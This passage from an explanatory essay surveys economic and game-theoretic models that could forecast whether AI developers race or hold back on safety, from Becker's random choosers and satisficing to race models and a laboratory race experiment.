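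Selection therefore partly supports a model in which developers pursue growth and avoid losses that their rivals would escape, such as lawsuits or departing customers. It does not support a model in which they weigh the harm to everybody. In the earlier release example, competition would tend to favour the company that counted only its own share of the loss, because it would release at risk levels that made the other company wait.

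### Order from random choices

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that some predictions of rational-agent models hold even if nobody is rational. Suppose many households each have $100 to spend on two goods that cost $10 a unit, and each household picks at random among the combinations that use up its money. On average they buy five units of each good. Now the price of the first good doubles to $20, and the government gives each household another $50 so that it can still afford five of each. A household can now buy at most 7.5 units of the first good, so the average purchase falls to 3.75. The price rise has reduced demand, as the rational-agent model predicts, even though the households chose at random.

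Becker also considered households that stick to their old purchases whenever they can. In this example, those that used to buy more than five units of the more expensive good can no longer afford their old basket. Some of them have to buy less of that good, so average demand for it falls here too.

The economist Israel Kirzner replied that Becker had taken prices as given. Somebody has to set prices and revise them when goods don't sell, and Kirzner thought this required people who act with a purpose. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, later replaced the people in an experimental market with computer programs that made random offers, and showed that setting and revising prices takes little purpose.

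*Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* (Duffy, 2004) describes an experiment in which six computer programs acted as buyers and six as sellers, alongside a parallel market with human traders. The programs traded in a double auction, where buyers and sellers can announce prices at any time and a trade happens when a bid meets an offer. They had no memory and did not learn. In one version, they could name any price from 0 to 200. In another, buyers never bid more than the good was worth to them, and sellers never asked for less than their cost. Prices swung wildly and never settled in the first version, but in the second they stayed fairly close to the level at which supply equals demand, and moved closer during each trading period.

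The random traders who couldn't make losses captured about 99% of the possible gains from trade, virtually the same as the human traders. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls that he and Gode spent months looking for a programming error that would explain this. They found many errors, but none that changed the result. They then worked out the mathematics of a simpler market, in which random traders would capture at least about 80% of the possible gains on average.

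The result has limits. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that random traders' average prices can be far from the theoretical price when supply and demand are asymmetric. Duffy notes that Gode and Sunder made traders buy or sell their units in a fixed order. Double auctions don't normally require this, and it seems to have affected the result. Sunder himself reports that outcomes in other kinds of market depend on how intelligent the traders are.

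These findings are more useful for forecasting markets than for supporting the rational-agent model. If random choosers and maximisers both buy less when prices rise, then falling demand is no evidence that people maximise. Becker acknowledged this in a passage quoted by the economics site Fresh Economic Thinking, writing that the main evidence for saying households act as if they were rational equally supports saying they act as if they were irrational. The essay *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) concludes that the assumption of rationality is superfluous. Predicting better than a random chooser is a low bar, and *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, a survey of six experiments that used Becker's random consumers as the alternative hypothesis, calls the as-if defence "weak" in several senses.

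Sundstrom (2014) warns against reading too much into Becker's remark that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". Demand may fall predictably as prices rise, but that doesn't show that the goods went to the people who valued them most.

The larger problem for forecasts about AI is that many important choices aren't constrained in this way. As Econlib, an economics website, points out, Becker's argument only works for constraints that directly limit what people can choose. If the price of AI chips doubles, a developer with a fixed budget will have to buy fewer of them, however its executives think. But a developer can usually afford either to release a finished model or to delay it for three months, so a forecast of that choice depends on what the executives want and believe.

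### When any motive is allowed

Another weakness of the as-if defence is that an analyst can protect it from any evidence by adding a motive afterwards, like the taste for civic duty in models of voting. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer call this kind of reasoning "heads I win, tails you lose". If any motive can be added after the fact, the model fits every possible choice and so can't predict which one people will make.

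In 1948, the economist Paul Samuelson tried to avoid guessing at motives by working only from choices. His rule was that someone who picks X when Y is available shouldn't pick Y another time when X is available. People could break this rule, but it is hard to test because they don't face the same choice twice at the same moment. A company that releases a risky model in March and delays a similar one in June might be inconsistent, or its aims might have changed.

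Amartya Sen gave an example of a choice that adding another motive explains badly. A boy offers a girl two apples, and she takes the bigger one. He is annoyed, though he says he would have taken the smaller one if he had chosen first. She replies that he got what he wanted. If he had simply wanted her to have the bigger apple, he would be pleased. He is annoyed because she broke a rule of politeness that he would have followed. Sen called this commitment, and distinguished it from sympathy, in which another person's gain makes one happier. An analyst can always add "obeying the rule" to the boy's utility function, but must already know about the rule to predict his choice.

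Fixing the goals and beliefs in advance makes the rational-agent model testable again, but only if the evidence for them comes from something other than the choice itself. For an AI company, that evidence could include how it pays its executives, what it has promised investors and its internal risk estimates. Suppose the analyst concludes that a company counts only its own losses and puts the risk of disaster at 10%. With the utilities used earlier, the company would accept any risk up to 35%, so the analyst should predict that it will release its AI model, and the prediction is wrong if the company delays.

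The analyst can then propose a new motive, but that motive is useful for forecasting only if it also applies to other choices. If the company delayed because it feared regulators, it should release sooner in countries where regulators are weak. If it was worried about its reputation, it should take more care over a public product than over a system that only its own staff will use.

### When a few non-maximisers matter

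Even a well-specified model will be wrong about some people, and how much that matters depends on how everyone else responds to them. Two actors' choices are strategic complements if one actor doing more of something makes the other want to do more of it too, and strategic substitutes if it makes the other want to do less. Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements*, found that when choices are complements, naive people influence the whole economy more than sophisticated people do, because the sophisticated have a reason to follow them. When choices are substitutes, the sophisticated have a reason to do the opposite, which offsets the naive people's mistakes.

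A small model shows the size of the effect. Suppose that in a large industry a share $s$ of companies always does 10 units too much of something, while the others respond to the industry average by moving $b$ units for every unit that it moves. The average excess $D$ is then

$$D = 10s+(1-s)\,bD \quad\text{so}\quad D=\frac{10s}{1-(1-s)b}$$

If a fifth of the companies are naive, $s$ is 0.2 and the results are:

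| How the others respond | Excess among the others | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| Complements ($b=0.8$) | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| No response ($b=0$) | 0 | 2.0 |
| Substitutes ($b=-0.8$) | −1.0 | 1.2 |

The same naive companies shift the average more than four times as far under complements as under substitutes.

Fehr and Tyran (2007), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, tested the idea on 76 students at the University of Zurich. They played in groups of four for 30 rounds. In each round, students chose a price from 1 to 30 and stated the average price they expected the other three to charge. Their earnings depended on their own price and the others' actual average. When the others raised their prices, the best response was to raise one's own price in ten of the groups and to lower it in the other nine. Fehr and Tyran kept the equilibrium and the earnings lost by departing from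 the best response the same in both versions.

After 15 rounds they gave all the students new payoff tables, which lowered the average equilibrium price from 25 to 12.5. They announced the change, let them study the tables and charged nothing for changing prices. If everyone had been rational and had expected the others to be rational, prices would have dropped to the new equilibrium at once in both versions.

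Under substitutes, average prices were never statistically distinguishable from the equilibrium after the change, and by the third round 92% of students chose exactly the equilibrium price. Under complements, the average price was 6.6 too high in the first round after the change. It remained significantly too high for eight rounds and took about twelve to adjust fully.

In both versions, students set prices close to the best response to the average they had predicted, so the problem under complements was their predictions. Fehr and Tyran classed 49% of students as having rational expectations after the change under substitutes, but only 26% under complements. They suggest that expecting old prices to continue is a more obvious and more expensive mistake under substitutes, where the best choice is far from what the naive players do. Under complements, a player who copies the naive players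 loses little and so has less reason to notice the mistake.

The main payoff tables showed earnings in money that students had to adjust for the price level, and some may have resisted lower prices because the figures looked smaller. To help separate the causes, Fehr and Tyran gave other groups tables with the adjustment already made. They conclude that both this confusion, known as money illusion, and a tendency to stay near the old price slowed the change.

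An AI race mostly resembles the complements version. If developers gain by being first, as race models assume, then when one company speeds up, the others have a reason to do the same. A single reckless developer, or one that merely looks reckless, could change the behaviour of several cautious ones. But a company that buys a large share of the available chips raises their price, so its rivals may buy fewer, and a company that falls too far behind may stop racing.

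When developers' choices are complementary, restraint can also spread. If a few developers slow down for reasons that a profit-maximising model leaves out, their rivals will feel less pressure to hurry. Fehr and Tyran saw something similar in pilot experiments with a different game. Players could earn more by keeping prices high together and tried hard to do so, and Fehr and Tyran redesigned the game to remove the opportunity. They note that many people are willing to cooperate if others do, which makes choices complementary even when the money payoffs alone don't make them so.

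A forecaster of an AI race therefore needs to know what developers expect of one another as well as what they want. Executives who believe that their rivals will never slow down may race, which is a sensible response to that belief, even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. The Zurich students learned the others' exact average price after every round. AI developers know much less about how careful their rivals are being, so they may take longer to correct a mistaken belief.

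## Bounded rationality: limited information, time and computation

The Zurich students had tables showing what every price would earn them, but most decisions come without such a table. People don't know all their options, can't work out what each one would lead to, and often have to choose before they have finished thinking. Economists call decision-making within these limits bounded rationality, an idea that goes back to the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) wrote that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform expected-utility calculations when they make complicated real choices.

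Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game can unfold in about $10^{24}$ legal ways, far too many for a player to examine. A player can instead look for a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, check the opponent's replies, and drop the move if one of them spoils it. In two positions that Simon tried, this meant examining fewer than 100 lines of play.

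### Searching until something is good enough

Simon called this kind of procedure satisficing. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reduce his basic version to three steps:

1. Set an aspiration level, which is the least that would be acceptable.
2. Examine the options one at a time and take the first that reaches the level.
3. If nothing reaches it within a fixed period, change the level and go back to step 2.

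Suppose an AI company discovers that its new model sometimes ignores instructions. It could patch the model and release it (worth 55 to the company), release it to a few selected customers (65), retrain it and launch three months late (80), or cancel it (20). A maximiser retrains the model. A satisficer's choice depends on its aspiration level and the order in which it considers the options.

| Order of search | Level 50 | Level 60 | Level 90, lowered by 10 after each failed search |
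|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, limited release, retrain, cancel | Patch | Limited release | Retrain |
| Retrain, limited release, patch, cancel | Retrain | Retrain | Retrain |
| Cancel, limited release, patch, retrain | Limited release | Limited release | Retrain |

The company in the top row has the same values as the one below it, but at a level of 50 it chooses an option worth 25 less. To predict that choice, a forecaster would need to know who drafts the proposals and which one reaches the executives first. Simon admitted that he had no theory to predict the order in which people examine their options.

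A company's past decisions may also not reveal the order in which it considers options. According to lecture slides from Columbia University, a chooser who always searches in the same order makes the same choices as some maximiser would. An analyst can write a utility function that ranks the acceptable options by their place in that order. The function will fit every past decision but fail when a new executive changes the order.

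To tell the two apart, researchers have to watch the search itself. Dean (2017) explains in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* that people who satisfice should choose the last option they looked at, unless they have looked at all of them. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) gave volunteers options whose values they had to work out from lists of positive and negative numbers, and recorded each volunteer's favourite at each moment. Most volunteers searched one option at a time and stopped when they found one that was good enough.

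Choosing a good aspiration level takes more information than using one. Simon worked out the best acceptance price for someone who is selling a house and must answer each offer before the next arrives. Suppose one offer comes each day, equally likely to be \$14,000, \$16,000 or \$18,000, and the seller has to take whatever comes on the last day. That last offer is worth \$16,000 on average, so on the day before, the seller should refuse anything lower. With this rule, the seller can expect about \$16,700 from the final two days, so a day earlier the seller should refuse \$16,000 as well. This calculation requires knowing the probability of every future offer. Simon expected real sellers to start with a high price and adjust it as offers came in.

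More generally, Simon expected aspiration levels to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. Persistent people respond to scarcity by looking for more options. Simon once gave students and friends a problem in which one option promised a very large profit or ruin, depending on an event whose probability they couldn't calculate. They disliked that option so much that they tried to invent new ones the problem didn't allow. This was only an informal trial, but the same behavior could easily spoil a forecast that assumes an AI company must either release or delay, because a company that can't calculate the odds of a gamble may come up with a third option.

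### What people do with their limits

Researchers who accept that rationality is bounded still disagree about its implications. Kahneman and Tversky kept the rational choice as the standard and studied how people depart from it, most famously in prospect theory. A forecaster using this approach finds the optimal choice, then adjusts the prediction in the direction of the known error. But psychologists have proposed so many mental shortcuts that it is often hard to predict which one people will use in a new situation, as Lieder and Griffiths (2020) point out in *Resource-rational analysis*.

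The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer studies where the simple rules that people use, called heuristics, work well. He and his coauthors distinguish risk, where the chooser knows every possible outcome and its probability, from uncertainty, where nobody can list the outcomes in advance. Satisficing usually does worse than calculating under risk, but under uncertainty there is no optimum to calculate, and a simple rule can beat a complicated one. Even Savage, who extended expected utility theory to unknown odds, thought the theory unsuitable for planning a picnic, because something unforeseen might happen.

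Artinger and Gigerenzer tested the idea on dealers who sell used cars online. A standard equilibrium model fitted the average price and the spread of prices well. But almost all the dealers followed a rule like Simon's, in which they started with a high price, waited a fixed time, then cut the price until the car sold. Dealers with more competitors waited less. The rule correctly predicted how asking prices moved over time, which the equilibrium model did not. It also explained why a dealer might ask different prices for two nearly identical cars, since one had been on offer for longer. Someone could use an equilibrium model to forecast AI prices in general, but forecasting one company's next move is more like predicting the price of a single car.

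Lieder and Griffiths treat thinking itself as a cost. In their resource-rational analysis, the best heuristic $h^*$ is the one that does best after subtracting the cost of using it:

$$h^*=\arg\max_{h}\Big(E[\text{utility of the result}\mid h]-E[\text{cost of thinking}\mid h]\Big)$$

The options are rules that a human brain can run, and each is judged by its results minus the value of the time and attention it takes from other decisions. People don't have to work out the best rule themselves, because evolution and learning have mostly found the rules for them. Suppose a quick rule produces results worth 70 on average and uses time and attention worth 5, while a careful analysis produces results worth 78 and uses time and attention worth 20. The quick rule is better, by 65 to 58. If the decision becomes ten times as important and both methods take the same time and attention as before, the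 careful analysis is better, by 760 to 695.

Resource-rational analysis predicts that people will usually think harder and choose better when more is at stake. If errors come from fixed flaws in the mind, raising the stakes should change little. On Gigerenzer's view, how well people choose depends mainly on whether their rule of thumb suits the environment, so changing the environment should matter more than changing the stakes.

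In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested how financial stakes affected the performance of 1,236 college students in Nairobi. The students faced four kinds of problem that people often get wrong, for example by neglecting how common something is when judging how likely it is. The highest stakes were 100 times the usual laboratory payment and came to more than a month's income. Students took 40% longer to answer at those stakes, but their performance improved only slightly or not at all.

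Lieder and Griffiths would predict the extra time, but the persistent errors fit Kahneman and Tversky's account better. The errors might persist because money can't give a student a better rule than the ones they already know, but this explanation makes the theory harder to test, because the analyst must know in advance which rules a person has. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. They also review experiments in which people judged which way dots were moving and earned more by answering quickly as well as correctly. People gathered more evidence than was worth the time, contrary to the usual complaint that they think too little.

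### Guessing what others will do

Nash equilibrium requires even more of people than expected utility does, because each player must also predict the others correctly. Level-k models assume that people take only a few steps of this reasoning. In the standard example, everyone in a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player picks at random, so a group of such players averages 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1 and picks 22. A level-$k$ player picks $50\times(2/3)^k$, which approaches 0, the only Nash equilibrium, as $k$ grows.

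Picking 0 is a poor choice if the others haven't reasoned that far. Suppose a fifth of the group is at level 0, half at level 1 and the rest at level 2. The average is then 33 and the winning number is 22, so the level-2 players win and a player who picks the equilibrium of 0 loses. The same can happen in a race to release a product. If a level-0 developer keeps to its announced launch date, a level-1 rival launches just before that date and a level-2 rival launches just before the level-1 developer. Launches get earlier with each further step of reasoning the companies take.

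Quantal response models deal with a different limit, which is that people make mistakes but tend to avoid expensive ones. In the usual version, called logit, the probability of choosing option $a$ is

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda u(b)}}$$

where $u(a)$ is the option's expected payoff and $\lambda$ measures how sensitive the chooser is to differences in payoff. With payoffs of 10 and 8, people choose the better option 50% of the time if $\lambda$ is 0, about 60% if it is 0.2 and about 88% if it is 1. If the worse option pays 2 instead of 8, the 60% rises to 83%, because the mistake now costs more. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of such probabilities in which every player responds in this way to the others' mistakes as well as to their intentions.

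Applied to the company that counts the whole loss of 500, the formula turns a sudden switch into a gradual one.

| Chance of disaster | Release minus delay | Chance of release, $\lambda=0.02$ | Chance of release, $\lambda=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +40 | 69% | over 99% |
| 10% | +10 | 55% | 88% |
| 11.7% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 15% | −20 | 40% | 2% |

The ordinary rational-agent model predicts release with certainty in the top two rows and delay with certainty in the bottom one. The quantal version makes the same choice more likely in each row, but with much less certainty near the threshold, which is sensible when the analyst has guessed the payoffs. Its weakness is that $\lambda$ depends on the units used for payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\lambda$ by ten, so an analyst can't take a value of $\lambda$ from games played for cents and apply it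 to a board deciding about billions.

### How these models compare with Nash equilibrium

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, pooled ten sets of experiments covering 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. They fitted each model to some of the games and tested it on the rest. In 82% of the games, at least one person chose an action that every Nash equilibrium gave a probability of zero, so Wright and Leyton-Brown let the equilibrium players choose at random some of the time.

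Even with this help, Nash equilibrium predicted worse than all five behavioural models in eight of the ten data sets and in the pooled data. The best model overall, which combined limited steps of reasoning with quantal response, significantly outperformed Nash in six data sets and in the pooled data, even when Wright and Leyton-Brown picked whichever equilibrium fitted the test results best. In one of the sources, the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt found ten games in which people played close to the equilibrium, but after small changes to each game, people no longer did.

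In one of the five behavioural models, the best fit had an average of between 0.51 and 0.59 reasoning steps, which implies that more than half of players choose at random. That may be true, but some of the behaviour classed as random may be behaviour that the model can't explain. In *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016), Wright and Leyton-Brown warn that people who ignore their opponents (level-0 players) aren't necessarily thoughtless, and that a wrong assumption about them also affects the predictions for every higher level.

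In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test. They generated 2,416 games in which each player had two options, and collected 93,460 decisions from 4,673 Americans. Each participant played 20 different games against changing opponents and saw no results until the end. Zhu and colleagues scored each theory's completeness, this time on a scale from random play (0%) to a neural network trained on the same data (100%).

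| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| One step of reasoning, quantal response and risk aversion | 82% |
| Two steps, with noise that varies from game to game | 96% |
| Steps and noise that both vary from game to game | 97% |

The 22% score is based partly on squared errors, which penalize overconfidence, so it isn't the percentage of games in which Nash equilibrium picks the right option. If 70% of people choose an option and the equilibrium predicts that everyone will, the squared error is $0.3^2=0.09$. A prediction of 50%, equivalent to a coin toss, has an error of only $0.2^2=0.04$. The equilibrium scores worse even though it correctly predicts the more popular option. It may therefore be better at predicting what most people will choose than its score suggests, but an analyst who needs probabilities should avoid it.

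Most of the improvement from 82% to 97% came from letting the amount of noise depend on the game. People chose more randomly when a game required more steps of reasoning or involved harder trade-offs. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people also took longer over the more complex games and felt less sure of their answers, though both correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24). The players were strangers who could see every payoff and earn a bonus of at most 50 cents. Zhu and colleagues note that real outcomes and intentions are often ambiguous, which would presumably make choices even noisier.

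### Which limits bind AI developers

A frontier AI developer has plenty of computing power and can pay staff to list the options, estimate their payoffs and check the sums, so arithmetic is not much of an obstacle. It also makes many decisions that give quick and clear results, such as setting prices or buying server capacity. Artinger and colleagues report that people who can learn from experience come close to the best rule for when to stop searching. A forecast based on profit maximisation is a reasonable start for decisions that the developer repeats and can learn from.

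The unfamiliarity of new systems is a more serious limit. Nobody can list everything a new kind of model might do before its release, so the developer faces uncertainty in Gigerenzer's sense, which faster calculation can't remove. More testing may find new failures but can't show that the list is complete.

Feedback helps developers overcome some of these limits. Customers complain about ordinary faults within hours, and a developer can fix them and see whether the complaints stop. But developers learn very little from feedback about rare disasters. A developer that releases a model also never sees what would have happened if it had waited, so it can't easily learn whether its threshold for delay was too high.

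Deadlines make careful analysis less worthwhile. In the earlier example, careful analysis was the better choice for the important decision, with a net value of 760 against 695 for the quick rule. If a rival is about to launch and the analysis would take weeks, the deduction for doing it might rise from 20 to 100. Its net value would then fall to 680, making the quick rule the better choice again. Extra staff can shorten the work, but a few executives still have to read it and agree. The company partly creates this limit itself, since it can often move its launch date, but it can't choose how quickly it comes to understand a new system.

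On Simon's account, a developer that has no version meeting its own safety standard by the launch date can search for another option or lower the standard. Searching takes time, which is short near a deadline, while lowering the standard can take one meeting. An outsider who assumes that the published standard is fixed may therefore wrongly predict that the developer will delay the release.

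## Race models of AI development and what happens when people play them

A developer that isn't ready to launch safely could simply postpone, but it may not want to if a rival is about to launch first. Many forecasts about AI rest on that pressure. The argument has three premises:

- The first developer to build a very capable system gains far more than the others.
- Safety work uses time and computing power that could have gone into speed.
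- Rivals won't wait for a developer that slows down.

Analysts conclude that every developer will cut safety, even those that would prefer a careful industry. Race models turn their argument into a game, in which the conclusion follows only for some payoffs.

### The original model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams.

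Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of a rival is worth $se$ to it, so the cut gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But the team had a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds to the risk of disaster, which costs $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and the cost balance when

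$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. The table shows the formula's results, along with the result when all teams know one another's capabilities.

| Teams | Enmity $e$ | Capability range $\mu$ | Chance of disaster, capabilities unknown | Chance of disaster, capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 42% |
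| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 42% |

More teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous. The race becomes safer when capability matters more, because cutting corners then helps a team less. Public information makes the race more dangerous, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead.

The top two rows assume an enmity of 1, meaning that a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Some people in AI may feel that way about some rivals, but an analyst who assumes it needs evidence. Halving the enmity reduces the chance of disaster in the two-team race from 50% to zero, at least when capabilities are unknown.

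### When a disaster would also ruin the winner

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the technology's future, objected to the arms-race comparison in TIME in 2023. In a classic arms race one side can come out ahead, but with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself", so rushing can be a mistake even for someone selfish. She compared the developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person sprints because he thinks he can at least do it more carefully than someone else in the crowd. A LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, credits Grace and makes the same case. A suspect in the prisoner's dilemma does better by confessing whatever the other suspect does, but a side in the AI race may not do better by building something that could kill both sides.

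A small game shows when she is right. Two developers each choose to race or hold back. If only one races, it wins a prize of 100. If both make the same choice, each gets 50. There is no risk of disaster if both hold back, a 10% chance if one races, and a 15% chance if both do. A disaster destroys the prize, and each developer loses $L$, whether or not it raced.

| Loss $L$ | Rival holds back: race / hold back | Rival races: race / hold back | Equilibrium |
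|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 / 50 | 27.5 / −10 | Both race |
| 600 | 30 / 50 | −47.5 / −60 | Both race or both hold back |
| 1,000 | −10 / 50 | −107.5 / −100 | Both hold back |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Once the loss passes 400, a developer would rather hold back if its rival does, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to hold back. Above 850, holding back is better whatever the rival does.

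*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that firms face a similar choice when they can change speed at any time. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster can happen only when the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety knowledge. Firms can race at full speed or "pace", staying level with safety knowledge. Let $\alpha$ be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, $\beta$ the rate at which a rival's progress lowers them, and $g$ the speed at which safety knowledge advances, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the disaster rate is constant whenever technology is ahead, racing is the only equilibrium when that rate is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, and pacing is the only equilibrium when it is above $(1-g)\alpha$. Between these two values, both are equilibria.

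With $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ and $g=0.5$, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so at a disaster rate of 0.6 the firms might race or pace. If safety research speeds up to $g=0.75$, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and pacing is the only possible outcome at that disaster rate. Faster safety research therefore reduces the danger both directly and by leaving firms less to gain from running ahead of the research.

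A rational developer may also race when its expected payoff from racing is negative. In the small game with a loss of 300, racing is the only equilibrium and each developer's expected payoff is −2.5. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found the same result in a model where firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Above a critical number of firms, they all race towards AGI even though achieving it has negative expected value. In a summary from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that they do so "because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out would still suffer any disaster, so it may as well try to win. Executives who called for a coordinated slowdown in 2026 while building as fast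 as they could may therefore have been consistent.

Grace's objection weakens the justification for racing more than it weakens the forecast that people will race. Grace (2026) draws this distinction herself in *AI as a Trojan horse race*. She notes that chess champions can play chess furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, and that cities can compete to drag in the largest wooden horse without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. The rational-agent model uses the developers' own beliefs, so it predicts that executives who estimate the loss at 100 will race even if the true loss is 1,000.

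### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

A large enough loss $L$ stops the race in the small game, but only because a second racer raises the chance of disaster. Suppose instead that the chance is 10% whether one developer races or both do. If its rival races, a developer then gets $45-0.1L$ by racing and $-0.1L$ by holding back, so racing is better by 45 however large $L$ is.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models AGI deployment as a race in which everyone suffers the catastrophe whoever causes it, so its size does not affect the decision to deploy first. Tan describes a "suicide region" in which rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A worse catastrophe widens this region, because players expect to lose by deploying in more cases while their reason to go first stays the same. Tan also predicts that warning shots (limited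 harmful or alarming incidents that could change how people treat larger risks) will not slow the race.

Changing the payoffs can eliminate the region. One way is to penalize only the developer that causes a disaster. In the altered game, a penalty of more than 450 on each developer that raced would remove the advantage of racing, since a 10% chance of losing 450 is an expected loss of 45. Another way is to split the prize equally among the developers whoever wins, so that none gains by racing.

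The cancellation depends on a rival that will race regardless. Tan contrasts the model with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who found that restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. They modelled players who have not yet started, while Tan assumes a race already under way in which the opponent accelerates by default. Tan's assumption may fit the last few weeks before a decisive launch. Over a longer period, developers can respond to each other repeatedly, so one that slows down might change what its rivals do. Even if it doesn't, with a loss of 1,000, holding back is the better choice if a second racer adds as little as five percentage points of risk.

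### Leaders, followers and what they can see

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one racer to be ahead of the other, unlike the models above. Two states each choose whether to pause work on superintelligence or to race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. There are four possible situations. In the first, both states fear a loss of control enough to pause. In the second, neither does and both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. In the third, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause too. In the fourth, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

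A forecaster who asks whether "the industry" will slow down would miss this last case, in which some developers slow down and others don't. Roussel and colleagues also found that uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing rational in more cases, since neither side can be sure a sprint would succeed. They argue that a moratorium could serve each state's own interest, and stress that the decision depends on how bad governments think a loss of control would be.

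In these models, the effect of letting rivals see each other depends on what they learn and whether they can respond. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and then choose once, and this information makes the race more dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms learn whether their rivals have stopped and can then stop too. If they can see this at once, they never push the technology past a certain limit, but if detection is slow enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. Publishing test scores could therefore speed up a race, while letting inspectors confirm a pause could slow it.

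Trust matters as well as visibility. If two sensible firms each think it likely enough that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

### How much faster a race would be

Most of these models predict only whether developers race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also estimates the race's speed and risk. In its model, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the labs followed a common rule on how much computing power they devote to research, this would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

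Gan presents these figures as an illustration. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the labs in the model would choose that scenario's speed. The model therefore assumes a fast race and can't be evidence that one will happen. It is more useful for comparing two causes of racing: labs want to win the prize, and each bears only some of the danger it creates. Competition for the prize explains about 65% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule if the full-speed risk is 75%, and 44% if the full-speed risk is 25%. These shares are averages over the two orders in which one can remove the causes.

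Gan also found that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone, because its rivals slow down only partly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise expect rivals to slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to caution. But a company deciding whether to slow down on its own needs to know how much its rivals would slow down, and estimates of that depend on guesses about the prize for winning.

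### An AI race in the laboratory

None of these models shows that people would behave as it predicts. The closest thing to a direct test was based on a model in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Players in this model copy whichever strategies earn more, without having to calculate the best one. If skipping safety makes development 1.5 times as fast and the prize is close, everyone is better off with safe development once the risk from skipping it passes 33%. But safe strategies spread only once the risk passes 78%, so between those figures imitation leaves all the players worse off.

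Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar race for money. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, and matched them in anonymous pairs. Each person played a company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round, at the same time as their rival. A Safe move took the company forward one step and an Unsafe move took it one and a half. Each round also paid a few points:

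| Player's move | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an expected length of nine rounds. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. Winners and tied players, but not losers, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. After each round, players saw both companies' moves, earnings, risk and progress.

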